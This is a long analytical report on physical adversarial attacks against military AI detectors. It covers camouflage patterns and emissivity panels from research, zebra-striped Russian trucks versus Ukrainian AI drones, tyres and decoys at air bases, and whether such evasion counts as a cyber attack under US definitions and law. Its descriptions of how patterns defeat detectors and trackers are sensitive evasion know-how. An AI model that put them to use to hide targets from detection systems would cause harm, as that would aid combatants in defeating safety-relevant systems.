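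Outdoors, the researchers put boards 1.2 metres square on car roofs and filmed them from drones. They report that the patterns worked from up to 90 or 100 metres away. The largest patches in RAND's Jeep trial were the same size but stopped having any effect at about 30 metres. This supports the view that the Jeep result depended on its particular patches and camera. However, the researchers give only example frames and effective ranges for the outdoor tests, without a detection rate. The thermal effect also needs daylight, so it should fade after dark.

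Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked detectors that combine visible and infrared images by making the object appear in slightly different places in the two. In drone images, the attack hid 78 percent of objects from YOLOv8, and still hid 52 percent after adversarial training. But the researchers created the shift by editing the infrared image, and paint cannot produce such a shift. Against another detector, the camouflaged patch alone succeeded in 44 percent of cases, which is closer to what a physical attacker could hope for than the 60 percent achieved with the shift added.

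The most direct challenge to retraining is a pattern that can change. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology worked on such patterns for thermal cameras. The patterns use emissivity, which is how strongly a surface radiates heat at a given temperature. The team first made fixed patterns from foil and tape and tested them on people, mostly at 2 to 8 metres.

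| Fixed pattern | Success in open country | Success in a city |
|---|---|---|
| General | 82% | 53% |
| Made for open country | 91% | 31% |
| Made for a city | 69% | 80% |

They then built a panel of 24 cells that can switch electrically between patterns. With the matching pattern, it succeeded in 82 percent of cases in open country and 56 percent in a city, so it was less effective than foil. Its advantage is that the wearer can switch patterns long before a defender could retrain a model. A defender could still train on both patterns, and a newer detector may already be harder to fool. In digital tests, the general pattern hid 81 percent of people from YOLOv5 but only 24 percent from YOLOv8. The researchers have not shown that the panel works on a vehicle or against a drone at realistic distances.

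### Tracking across video frames

A pattern has to keep working for as long as the vehicle is in the camera's view. Zhang and colleagues consider an attack that succeeds in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. The researchers conclude that a clever algorithm could link these detections into an accurate track.

The 3.3 seconds between detections is an average, and the actual gaps would vary. If each frame independently had a 1 percent chance of detection, a detector processing 30 frames per second would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the vehicle at least once in 10 seconds (1 − 0.99^300).

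Zhang and colleagues note that they assumed uncorrelated errors in their estimate, but the angle, light and distance hardly change between frames a thirtieth of a second apart, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. A simple way to model this is to suppose that each success or failure lasts for a certain time before the next independent trial. In this model, the detector still finds the vehicle in 1 percent of all frames.

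| How long each outcome lasts | Independent trials in 10 seconds | Average time between detections or bursts of detections | Chance of no detection in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 300 | 3.3 seconds | 5% |
| 3 frames | 100 | 10 seconds | 37% |
| 1 second | 10 | 100 seconds | 90% |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 1,000 seconds | 99% |

If each detection outcome lasts one second, an attack with the same 99 percent success rate hides the vehicle for a whole 10-second pass about nine times out of ten. The success rate alone is not enough to determine which row applies.

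Isolated detections are also hard to use. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in 3.3 seconds, so on a busy road the tracker has to determine whether two detections belong to the same truck and distinguish them from occasional false positives. Correlation helps the defender here, because a burst of 30 consecutive detections, though rarer, gives the tracker a position, a direction and a speed.

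Lou and colleagues found that vehicle camouflage often fails sharply at certain angles, so the drone's operator can make long runs of missed frames less likely by circling the road. Circling takes time, though, and an attack drone on a single approach sees the truck from nearly the same direction throughout.

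## Camouflage and decoys observed in war

Ukrainian drones have been hunting Russian supply trucks far behind the front since early 2026, and in late May some of those trucks appeared with zebra stripes. The stripes can mislead a model only where Ukrainian forces use one to help find or attack the trucks.

### How much of the hunt is automated

In June 2025 neither army used AI drones at scale, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation. Both mostly had machine vision for the last part of the flight. An operator picked a target, and the drone memorised its image and followed it even if jamming cut the radio link. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

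*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes how AI guidance for the final approach spread quickly, to short-range quadcopters in 2025 and to fixed-wing drones such as the Hornet in 2026. Higher success rates were a strong incentive to adopt it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the US think tank CSIS, reports that 10 to 20 percent of drones successfully engage a target without autonomous navigation, compared with 70 to 80 percent with it.

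The best figure for the Hornet comes from *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). An unnamed defence source told Rozouvan in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Both claims rest on this one source, and the article places the strikes inside Russia, whereas the striped trucks drive on roads in occupied Ukraine.

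"AI guidance and targeting" also covers two jobs. During the search, a detector has to find and identify a truck in a landscape. During the final approach, a tracker has to find the same object in each new frame, but doesn't need to identify it. Paint can disrupt the search, but it probably does little against a tracker, and bold stripes may even be easier to follow than plain green.

*How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as explaining that an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where the onboard computer takes over, looks for military equipment and marks what it recognises. An officer of the Azov corps, which flies Hornets, told The War Zone, for *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the drones can identify and attack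 a target without an operator. His unit's policy is that the operator makes the decision, and both the operator and the AI tools pick out targets. He did not say what share of targets the AI tools pick out, and without that figure it is hard to judge how much a misled detector matters.

### Stripes and swirls

The first dated report seems to be from 30 May 2026, when the outlet Defense Express described a photograph of a KamAZ truck with black and white stripes (cited in UNITED24 Media, *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*). Another picture spread on Telegram the next day. By 1 June, Newdick had collected images of KamAZ and Ural trucks in two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaflike swirls. Both patterns covered most of each truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres.

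RFE/RL took the swirls as a possible sign that the Russians were already changing the pattern. But both patterns had appeared within about two days of the first report, so two crews could just as well have painted their trucks differently from the start. The photographs show that some trucks had the paint, but not how many, or whether any of them had driven under a searching drone.

One of the Russian military bloggers who posted the pictures wrote that the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet's guidance, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report carried by Modern Ghana. The timing makes this believable. In late May, Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* reported the wrecks of at least 45 heavy trucks beside two highways in the occupied south, and the outlet's staff confirmed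 the locations of 28 attacks.

Probably no one computed the pattern against the Hornet's detector. Russian forces captured a Hornet that spring and took it apart, but it came without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. They could still have computed a pattern on a substitute model. White paint brushed over a green truck looks more like a crew's own idea, though a photograph cannot rule out a computed pattern.

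The Russian report *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (www1.ru, 31 May 2026) said that nobody had yet reported how well the striped paint worked. As of early December 2026, there was still no public count of strikes on striped trucks versus plain ones.

### Experts, bloggers and a commander

Without data, people with very different interests gave their opinions. Humphreys, who holds that the stripes put a truck outside a detector's training distribution, told RFE/RL that the detector would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint and force another round of retraining, so any one pattern would work only briefly. However, Ukraine need not wait for thousands of photographs. Newdick points out that developers can train such algorithms in a digital environment, where adding stripes to a model truck is easy.

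Several Russian bloggers doubted that zebra-stripe paint would work. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) collects their comments. The channel Military Informant thought it unlikely that broken silhouettes would affect current algorithms, but added that only practice would show. Kirill Fedorov considered the paint useless against manually piloted drones. The channel Two Majors joked that the stripes would help only in a herd of zebras. It showed a striped truck to the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which recognised both the truck and the camouflage.

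These bloggers support the Russian side, so their doubts are more credible than their praise would be. But the chatbot test is a poor substitute for a test on a Hornet. A chatbot runs on large servers and can spend several seconds on one clear photograph, while a Hornet, which reportedly costs 6,000 dollars, has to search moving video with a computer small enough to fit inside it. In experiments by Lou and colleagues, large general-purpose models were also much harder to fool with painted cars than ordinary detectors were.

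Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that his units would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and a commander in his position would want Russian crews to believe that painting is a waste of time, whether or not it is. The Azov officer also told The War Zone in June that no Russian tactic was yet protecting the trucks, but the countermeasures he named were nets and men with shotguns, not paint.

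A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops battlefield technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians were continuously adapting, but he declined to give specifics. If that is accurate, at least some camouflage caused enough trouble for the Ukrainians to respond, though he may have been talking about nets or smoke.

Kolesnyk and Humphreys could both be right. Humphreys was describing a model operating without human help, and he added that a person can easily spot the truck's disguise. Kolesnyk was describing strikes, which in Ukraine usually involve a person.

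Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence institute, told France 24 that the stripes' effect would depend on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, expected the stripes to give very little protection where detection relies mainly on heat, because they don't change how a vehicle looks in infrared. That is right for a hot engine at night, but in sunshine the stripes might show up faintly in a thermal image, as the printed boards in *CDUPatch* did.

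Retraining carries its own risk. Marijan warned that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might start to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle, and Kyiv Post reports that army trucks and private cars drive side by side on the highways to Crimea. Newdick sees the distinctive pattern as an advantage for the Ukrainians, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck and a drone could learn to hunt for the stripes. The same retrained model could both find striped trucks and wrongly flag civilian vehicles.

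### Counting burnt trucks

A video of a striped truck in flames would show only that paint does not always save a truck. To measure the paint's effect, one would need to know how many striped and plain trucks drove the road and how many of each the drones destroyed. The open-source project Oko Gora counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May, according to Charter 97, but it did not count the trucks that got through.

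The videos are also a biased sample. Ukrainian units publish their hits, but trucks that go undetected are not filmed, so the footage would not show the paint working even if it worked perfectly.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether the paint works. If drones hit one truck in ten on a road each month, 20 striped trucks would have about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of all surviving the month even if the stripes had no effect. Even a complete count of losses would therefore be weak evidence until many more trucks had been painted. A fair comparison would also need unpainted trucks with similar cargo on similar roads. Crews might paint the trucks they most fear losing, such as fuel tankers, which drones attack most often anyway. The painted trucks could then be hit more often even if the paint helped.

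A harder problem is that an operator's presence can hide a large effect on the model. In an invented example, stripes halve a detector's chance of finding a truck, but an operator watching the video notices some of the trucks the detector misses.

| Truck | Detector finds it | Operator notices it when the detector doesn't | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Striped, equally visible to people | 40% | 50% | 70% |
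| Striped, more visible to people | 40% | 80% | 88% |

In the last row, the paint badly impairs the detector, but the drone team finds almost as many trucks as before because the operator notices the stripes. Strike figures would therefore barely change. If a unit trusted those figures and let its drones search without operators, it would find only 40 percent of the striped trucks.

Ukraine could test in an afternoon whether paint affects detection by its own drones. It would fly a Hornet over a painted truck and a plain one and compare the detector's scores. It may well have done so. Neither side has a reason to publish such results, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without access to the secret models.

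### What changes as a drone comes closer

Drones observe Russian trucks from much closer than the aircraft and satellites that RAND's researchers had in mind when they concluded that patches pose little risk. One Russian blogger says Hornets usually search the roads from about 200 metres up, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), another France 24 report, published by Modern Ghana. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

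The number of pixels across an object is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. For example, if one pixel covers a metre at 1,000 metres, a truck 8 metres long seen from the side spans 8 pixels at that distance, and stripes 40 centimetres wide on the truck are each less than half a pixel wide.

| Distance | Truck's length in the image | Width of one stripe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 4 pixels | 0.2 pixels |
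| 1,000 m | 8 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 200 m | 40 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 50 m | 160 pixels | 8 pixels |

At 1,000 metres, each pixel averages more than two stripes, so the truck looks grey and the pattern is not visible. The change from green to grey may still affect a detector's output. At 200 metres, the stripes are just visible and the truck covers 25 times as many pixels. A drone that recognises trucks at a kilometre presumably has a longer lens than this one, so the stripes would also be visible from further away.

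From close up, the extra pixels also show more of the truck, so a detector can use the wheels, the gap behind the cab and the shadow on the road. Over several frames, it can also use movement. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026), a news item on how AI drones affect camouflage, quotes a Russian Telegram channel that made this argument about Russia's own drones in August, after footage of a strike on a Ukrainian armoured vehicle that carried a rocket launcher and stood under trees. The channel wrote that the algorithms no longer need a full silhouette and can combine fragments of a vehicle, its movement and changes between successive frames. The channel has an obvious interest in praising Russian drones, and footage of a hit cannot show which cue gave the vehicle away or whether a person found it first.

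The principle is still sound. Stripes don't hide a vehicle's movement or change its shadow, but the crews who painted over the wheels and tyres removed a cue that seems to have helped a detector recognise a painted car in simulation. Whether the pattern or the other cues matter more as the drone approaches depends on what its detector learned to rely on, and a developer who expects odd paint can train it to rely on shape.

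### Tyres on bombers

Russian forces had tried something similar on aircraft three years before. Satellite images from August 2023 show Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid over their wings and fuselages. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested the tyres could break up the aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse missiles that find their targets by image matching. Others thought the tyres were meant to shield the aircraft from small drones.

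Unlike a trained detector, an image-matching seeker relies on a reference picture of the target, which planners load before launch. As the missile approaches, the seeker scores how well that picture matches each part of the camera image and steers towards the best match. In a simple version, half the pixels in each picture are light (+1) and half are dark (−1), and the score is the average product of corresponding pixels. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

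Now suppose tyres on the bomber reverse 30 percent of its pixels, spread evenly over the light and dark areas. The other 70 percent match the reference, so the score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the seeker requires 0.5, it rejects the bomber. If a painted outline on the concrete nearby differs from the reference in only 20 percent of pixels, it scores 0.6 and the missile heads for the outline. Real seekers are more elaborate and may also match runways and buildings, which the tyres don't alter.

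A detector learns from many examples instead of relying on one reference picture, so it can recognise a bomber in a place that nobody photographed in advance. It is also harder to correct, because its owner has to retrain it, while the owner of an image-matching missile can load a new picture of the bomber with tyres laid on it. Some drones use both methods. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its drones navigate by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, then use trained visual patterns to recognise equipment.

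The evidence that the tyres were meant to confuse image-matching seekers is weaker than its reputation suggests. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation by the US military. Moore said at a public discussion about AI that, with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In the quoted remarks, she was talking about computer vision models, not missile seekers, and she did not report that any weapon had missed. Her remark is good evidence that a senior technologist knew of models with this weakness. The War Zone inferred the link to Ukrainian missiles, which is reasonable because Ukraine was starting to use missiles with infrared imaging seekers at about the time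 the tyres appeared.

Moore worried most about how long it takes to respond. If retraining takes six months and the other side then puts something else on the wings, she said, the computer vision work has achieved very little. She wanted users near the front to be able to label new images and start retraining a model themselves.

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with small drones hidden in trucks. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes the operation as a major blow to the bomber fleet. The attack does not show whether the tyres work, because a pilot who steers a drone by live video recognises a bomber with or without them.

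### Decoys and automated recognition

Russia painted decoy outlines of Tu-95s on the concrete at Engels-2. At a naval base, it painted the outline of a submarine and added a fake sail, the tower on top of the hull. The War Zone thinks both were most likely meant to lure imaging seekers away from real targets, but it cites no case of a missile hitting either decoy.

Both armies have used dummy vehicles throughout the war, and both have hit many of them. These strikes are seldom evidence that a decoy fooled software, because a video of a drone hitting a dummy doesn't show whether software or a person chose the target. There are almost no well-documented cases of a decoy fooling an automated recogniser with no operator involved in the choice.

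The closest wartime example to a physical evasion attack is an accident. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then turns aside at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Nothing suggests that anyone had arranged the debris as a decoy, and the error was one of tracking, since the drone had already locked onto its target. The footage shows that an automated system can switch from a vehicle to debris, but not that an opponent can deliberately make it do so.

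Claims that newer software can detect decoys have no better support. Ukraine's defence ministry says its system can distinguish real equipment from dummies by geometry, surface texture and heat, and CSIS writes that AI software counters decoys and camouflage. Neither gives an error rate. Using several cues should help against a cheap inflatable, which has the right outline but no warm engine. A dummy with a heater inside would be a better test. In 2024, General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, similarly said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, and that decoys would have to imitate an aircraft's signature and the routine activity around it.

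### The cardboard box

The best-known story about soldiers beating a detector does not come from a war. In January 2023 the journalist Shashank Joshi posted an extract from *Four Battlegrounds*, a then-forthcoming book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre, and news sites picked it up. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) recast the story as a US Army test of security cameras. Despite its headline, Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a robot with a sensor, built under Squad X, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to help infantry notice people approaching.

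Scharre heard the story from Phil Root of DARPA. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they had to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a small, stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked. Task & Purpose does not say how the other three did it.

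Root managed Squad X, so he was in a position to know. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) confirms that the programme tested its systems with Marines at Twentynine Palms in California. The article does not mention the game, which may have taken place elsewhere, since fir trees are scarce in the desert around Twentynine Palms. Every version of the story goes back to Root's recollection, so all of them together should count as one case report.

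Even if the account is accurate, the result is modest. If the system had detected each Marine with a probability of 31 percent, all eight would still have got through about one time in twenty. The box was tried only once, with two people under it. The account also gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up to the robot normally that day, so there is no baseline for comparison.

The explanation is plausible, though. The system had learned from people walking, not somersaulting. A guard would have been suspicious of a box that moved and giggled, but a detector trained only to find people is not designed to report boxes. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test was no indication of what AI could do in 2023.

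## What cyber definitions require, and where a painted truck falls

A crew that paints stripes on its truck wants an enemy drone's computer to give a wrong answer. Most official US definitions of a cyber attack don't cover this, although many people would call it one. The way the US military classifies an action can determine who pays for it, who is responsible for it and who may order it, according to *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Army Cyber Institute at West Point.

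### The definitions

Suppose the drone belongs to the US armed forces. Their basic policy on protecting computers is the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), usually cited as Instruction 8500.01. *DoW Issuances*, a list the department keeps under its new name, the Department of War, still included the instruction in September 2026, with administrative changes from 2019. The instruction covers all the department's information technology, including hardware and software built into special-purpose systems, so it applies to the drone's detector.

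The instruction takes its definition of cybersecurity from a 2008 presidential directive but does not quote it. The *cybersecurity* entry in NIST's online glossary gives the wording. Cybersecurity means preventing damage to computers and electronic communications, and protecting and restoring them and the information they contain. The aim is to ensure availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality and nonrepudiation (which prevents people from later denying that they sent a message). The definition does not specify how the harm must reach the computer.

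NIST's *Cyber Attack* quotes several definitions of the term, including two from CNSSI 4009, the US government's glossary for national security systems. Both require the attack to take place in or through cyberspace. An older edition, which some NIST guides still use, required an attack "via cyberspace". The 2022 edition adopts the definition of "cyberspace attack" from joint doctrine, which all the US armed services share. That definition covers actions taken in cyberspace that either cause noticeable denial there, through degradation, disruption or destruction, or cause manipulation that leads to denial in the physical world. According to Olson and colleagues, joint doctrine counts computer systems and embedded processors as parts of cyberspace. The drone's computer is therefore in cyberspace, but the painted truck is not.

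The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It would hardly deter an enemy crew in wartime, but courts have spent decades interpreting its terms. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) identify two offences under the Act that cover the most common attacks on machine learning. The access offence is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, or in excess of it, and obtaining information. The damage offence is knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information.

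| Definition | Test | Does the painted truck meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (Instruction 8500.01) | A computer, or information in it, is at risk | Yes, the drone's computer |
| Cybersecurity (Instruction 8500.01) | It could suffer damage or lose a property such as integrity | Only if integrity includes correct output |
| Cyber attack (current wording) | The action takes place in cyberspace | No, it takes place on the truck |
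| Cyber attack (current wording) | It causes noticeable denial, or manipulation that leads to physical denial | Partly: detection gets worse, but perhaps nobody notices |
| Cyber attack (older wording) | The attack goes via cyberspace | No |
| Access offence | Someone accesses the computer without authorisation or beyond it | No |
| Access offence | That person obtains information | No |
| Damage offence | Someone transmits a program, information, code or command | Disputed |
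| Damage offence | This impairs integrity or availability without authorisation | Disputed |

The stripes mislead the drone and may prevent a strike, but the current definition covers "manipulation" only when it results from actions in cyberspace, and painting a truck isn't one. The word "noticeable", which fits a crashed server, is another obstacle because the paint works best when nobody on the other side notices anything.

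Paint doesn't fit much better under electromagnetic attack, which joint doctrine defines as using electromagnetic energy, directed energy or antiradiation weapons to attack people, facilities or equipment. The stripes reflect sunlight, but the crew directs no energy at the drone. A corner reflector comes closer because it returns the radar's own pulse.

### Why the security tools find nothing wrong

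Suppose security staff inspect the drone after it missed the truck. They check the software's signature, the access controls and the intrusion detection system.

The developer computes a short fingerprint of the program and the model's parameters and signs it with a secret key. Before running the model, the drone recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. If someone had changed even one of the millions of parameters, the fingerprints would differ. Painting a truck changes none of them, so the fingerprints match.

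Access controls determine which people and programs may read data or give commands. The camera had permission to send pictures to the detector, and the detector to send results to the operator. The truck's crew never logged in, opened a file or sent a command, so there was no request for the controls to block.

The intrusion detection system searches network traffic and logs for known attack patterns and unusual activity. A picture of a striped truck has the same format and number of pixels as a picture of a plain one, and the object detector takes about as long to process it. If the log records only the boxes the detector keeps, a missed truck and an empty road produce the same entry, with no detections.

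A log that also recorded the discarded boxes would help only a little, because the truck's box would not stand out among those of sheds and rocks.

All these tools would report a healthy system, and they would be correct about what they check. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a check on inputs, but it mainly concerns their format and whether their values are acceptable, and a photograph of a striped truck is valid on both counts.

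A patch finder examines what the picture shows, but it only estimates whether the picture contains a patch, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a road should look like. A signature check gives a definite answer because the developer knows exactly what the file should contain.

### Whether tricking a computer is hacking

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to several invented cases. In one, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limit signs. A car fails to stop, and someone is injured.

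A prosecutor could argue that the founder caused the sign to transmit "information" to the car and so endangered the public. If the founder had broken into the car and caused the same crash by altering its software, the act would almost certainly apply. The defence could reply that the founder bypassed no security measure, and that changing a road sign is hardly a transmission under the act. It could also dispute that the detector was damaged "without authorization", since a car's camera accepts whatever is on the road. Calo and colleagues consider the arguments about equally strong and conclude that the law is unclear.

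They also discuss two real cases that a court might use as precedents. In *United States v. Mitra*, the defendant jammed a radio system used by police and emergency services, and the court treated the radio signal as a transmission under the act. In *United States v. Kane*, the defendant discovered that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but did not apply the act, because he had not circumvented any security.

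The painted truck is more like the poker machine, because its crew sends no signal of its own and uses only the input that the camera accepts from everyone. But *Kane* is unpublished and carries little weight as precedent. Calo and colleagues also find that courts tend to read the act more broadly when public safety is at stake, as it was with the emergency radio.

Siva Kumar and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion about a hypothetical case in which a paying user of an online image recognition service submits altered pictures to get a wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of attack they examine, this is the only one they find to be neither offence under any reading of the act.

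Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a split among appeals courts over when a legitimate user "exceeds authorized access". Four courts counted access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or terms of service. Three required the user to get round a technical barrier. A user who submits altered pictures does neither, so the split makes no difference to evasion. In 2021 the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. The access offence fits a truck crew even less well than a paying user, because the crew has no account and obtains no information from the drone.

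Siva Kumar and colleagues' conclusion about the damage offence is weaker. They argue that evasion causes no damage because it destroys or corrupts no files and leaves the data complete and usable. In reprogramming, special queries make a model do something its owner never intended, such as counting squares with an image classifier. These queries don't alter the model's files either, but Siva Kumar and colleagues hold that they do cause damage because they impair the system's integrity. They do not explain why making a model do an unintended task impairs its integrity but making it give a wrong answer does not.

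A prosecutor could also argue that a list of vehicles is incomplete data if a truck is missing from it. The defence could answer that the truck was never on the list, so nobody removed it.

Other hacking laws also centre on access. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, defines illegal access as access to a computer system "without right", according to Calo and colleagues. The truck's crew has no access to the perception system.

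### Definitions that include the paint

Some writers on AI security classify an attack by its effect on the computer rather than the route it takes. Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2019) argues that physical objects, such as a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, can now serve as tools of cyber attack. Lohn's primer treats inputs that cause mistakes as attacks on a model's integrity. Both usages are reasonable in a text about what can go wrong, but they do not bind a government department.

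The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, took another approach in its comments on a draft of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It tied attacks to breaches of a stated security policy, so whether the paint is an attack depends on what the drone's owner has written down. The crew breaches nothing if the policy is that only authorised staff may change the model, but it does breach a policy that opponents must not be able to hide a truck from the detector by changing its colour. This approach gives owners a reason to state what their models must withstand. Its weakness is that if an owner never does so, hiding a truck this way doesn't count as an attack, even when the drone misses it.

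The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy classifies evasion as an integrity violation, in which an attacker deliberately interferes with an AI system so that it performs badly against its intended objectives and produces outputs that suit the attacker. Paint that hides a truck from a drone fits this description. But the taxonomy is guidance and does not change what "integrity" means in laws or military instructions.

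Cyber definitions usually give "integrity" a narrower meaning. NIST's glossary page *integrity* collects about two dozen definitions, and most concern data that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed. US information security law uses the word in this sense, as does Instruction 8500.01, which takes its definition from NIST's catalogue of security controls. By this standard, the drone's picture has full integrity, because it shows the painted truck exactly as it looked.

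NIST's *system integrity*, a definition from an older handbook, comes closer to the problem. It describes the quality of a system that performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. The definition seems to assume that a system will work properly if nobody manipulates it. The painted truck is a counterexample, because the paint impairs the drone's detector although nobody has manipulated the drone.

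Satellite navigation provides a precedent for a wider meaning of integrity. For positioning, navigation and timing services such as GPS, one definition in NIST's glossary describes integrity as the trust that users can place in the correctness of the information, and requires timely warnings when they should not use the data. NIST has also adapted the definition of cybersecurity to cover the devices that generate navigation data.

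A false radio signal can mislead a navigation receiver from outside without changing any of its files, much as paint misleads a detector. The comparison is limited because a navigation service can specify how far a reported position may be from the true one, whereas it is much harder to specify which trucks, in which paint and at what distance, a detector must find.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the US texts. The cybersecurity provisions of Article 15 require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protective measures must address inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion").

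Stripes painted to mislead a detector would count as an input designed to make a model err, even if the crew computed nothing. A net hung only to hide a truck from human eyes would not, because nobody designed it to mislead a model. But the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its duties don't apply to a drone used only by the military, even though its definition covers the paint.

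### How catalogues record the weakness

Security staff rely on public catalogues to learn about flaws, and most are built around products. The US National Vulnerability Database lists a flaw under a number, with the affected software and versions, so that users can check whether they need a patch.

According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the first entry for an exploited vulnerability in a machine learning system concerned Proofpoint, an email filter. Two researchers copied its model, worked out offline which messages would get through, and then sent them. The entry concerns scores that the filter placed in email headers, which helped the researchers build their copy. The manufacturer could make the model harder to copy by no longer publishing the scores, but that would not help it recognise the messages it had missed.

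CERT, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, described the underlying weakness in a single note. It warned that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the method used in most of the field, are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification. The note lists no faulty version and no simple patch, so an administrator can do little with it beyond learning that the problem exists.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two catalogues that fit the attack better. Its list of common software weaknesses has an entry for recognition systems that do not properly detect or handle inputs altered to mislead them. ATLAS, its collection of attack techniques against AI systems, includes evading a model and gaining access to the physical environment where the model's data comes from. It also describes a physical evasion attack that MITRE's own testers carried out on a commercial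 face identification service. The security profession therefore has names for what the truck's crew does, but the owner of a particular drone can't learn from these entries whether its detector would miss the truck.

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and researchers at Stanford held a workshop on how well AI vulnerabilities fit existing cybersecurity processes. In their report on the workshop, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) recommend that organisations try to extend those processes to AI, although AI vulnerabilities can be harder to define and fix than ordinary software flaws. They also see no need for now to amend anti-hacking laws to cover attacks on AI.

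An ordinary catalogue entry works badly for the painted truck. It might record that version 4 of a detector misses trucks with white stripes. After the owner retrains the model, version 5 detects those trucks and the entry is closed, but version 5 may miss trucks with swirls. A military owner would also have good reason to keep the entry secret.

### Wording, interpretation and tools

Painting a truck does not meet the definition of "cyber attack", because no reasonable reading of "actions taken in cyberspace" includes it. The 2022 edition of CNSSI 4009 defines "attack" alone more broadly, as malicious activity of any kind that aims to degrade, disrupt or destroy a system's resources or its information, to deny their use, or to collect them. Painting the truck arguably meets this definition, since the crew is trying to degrade the performance of the drone's detector.

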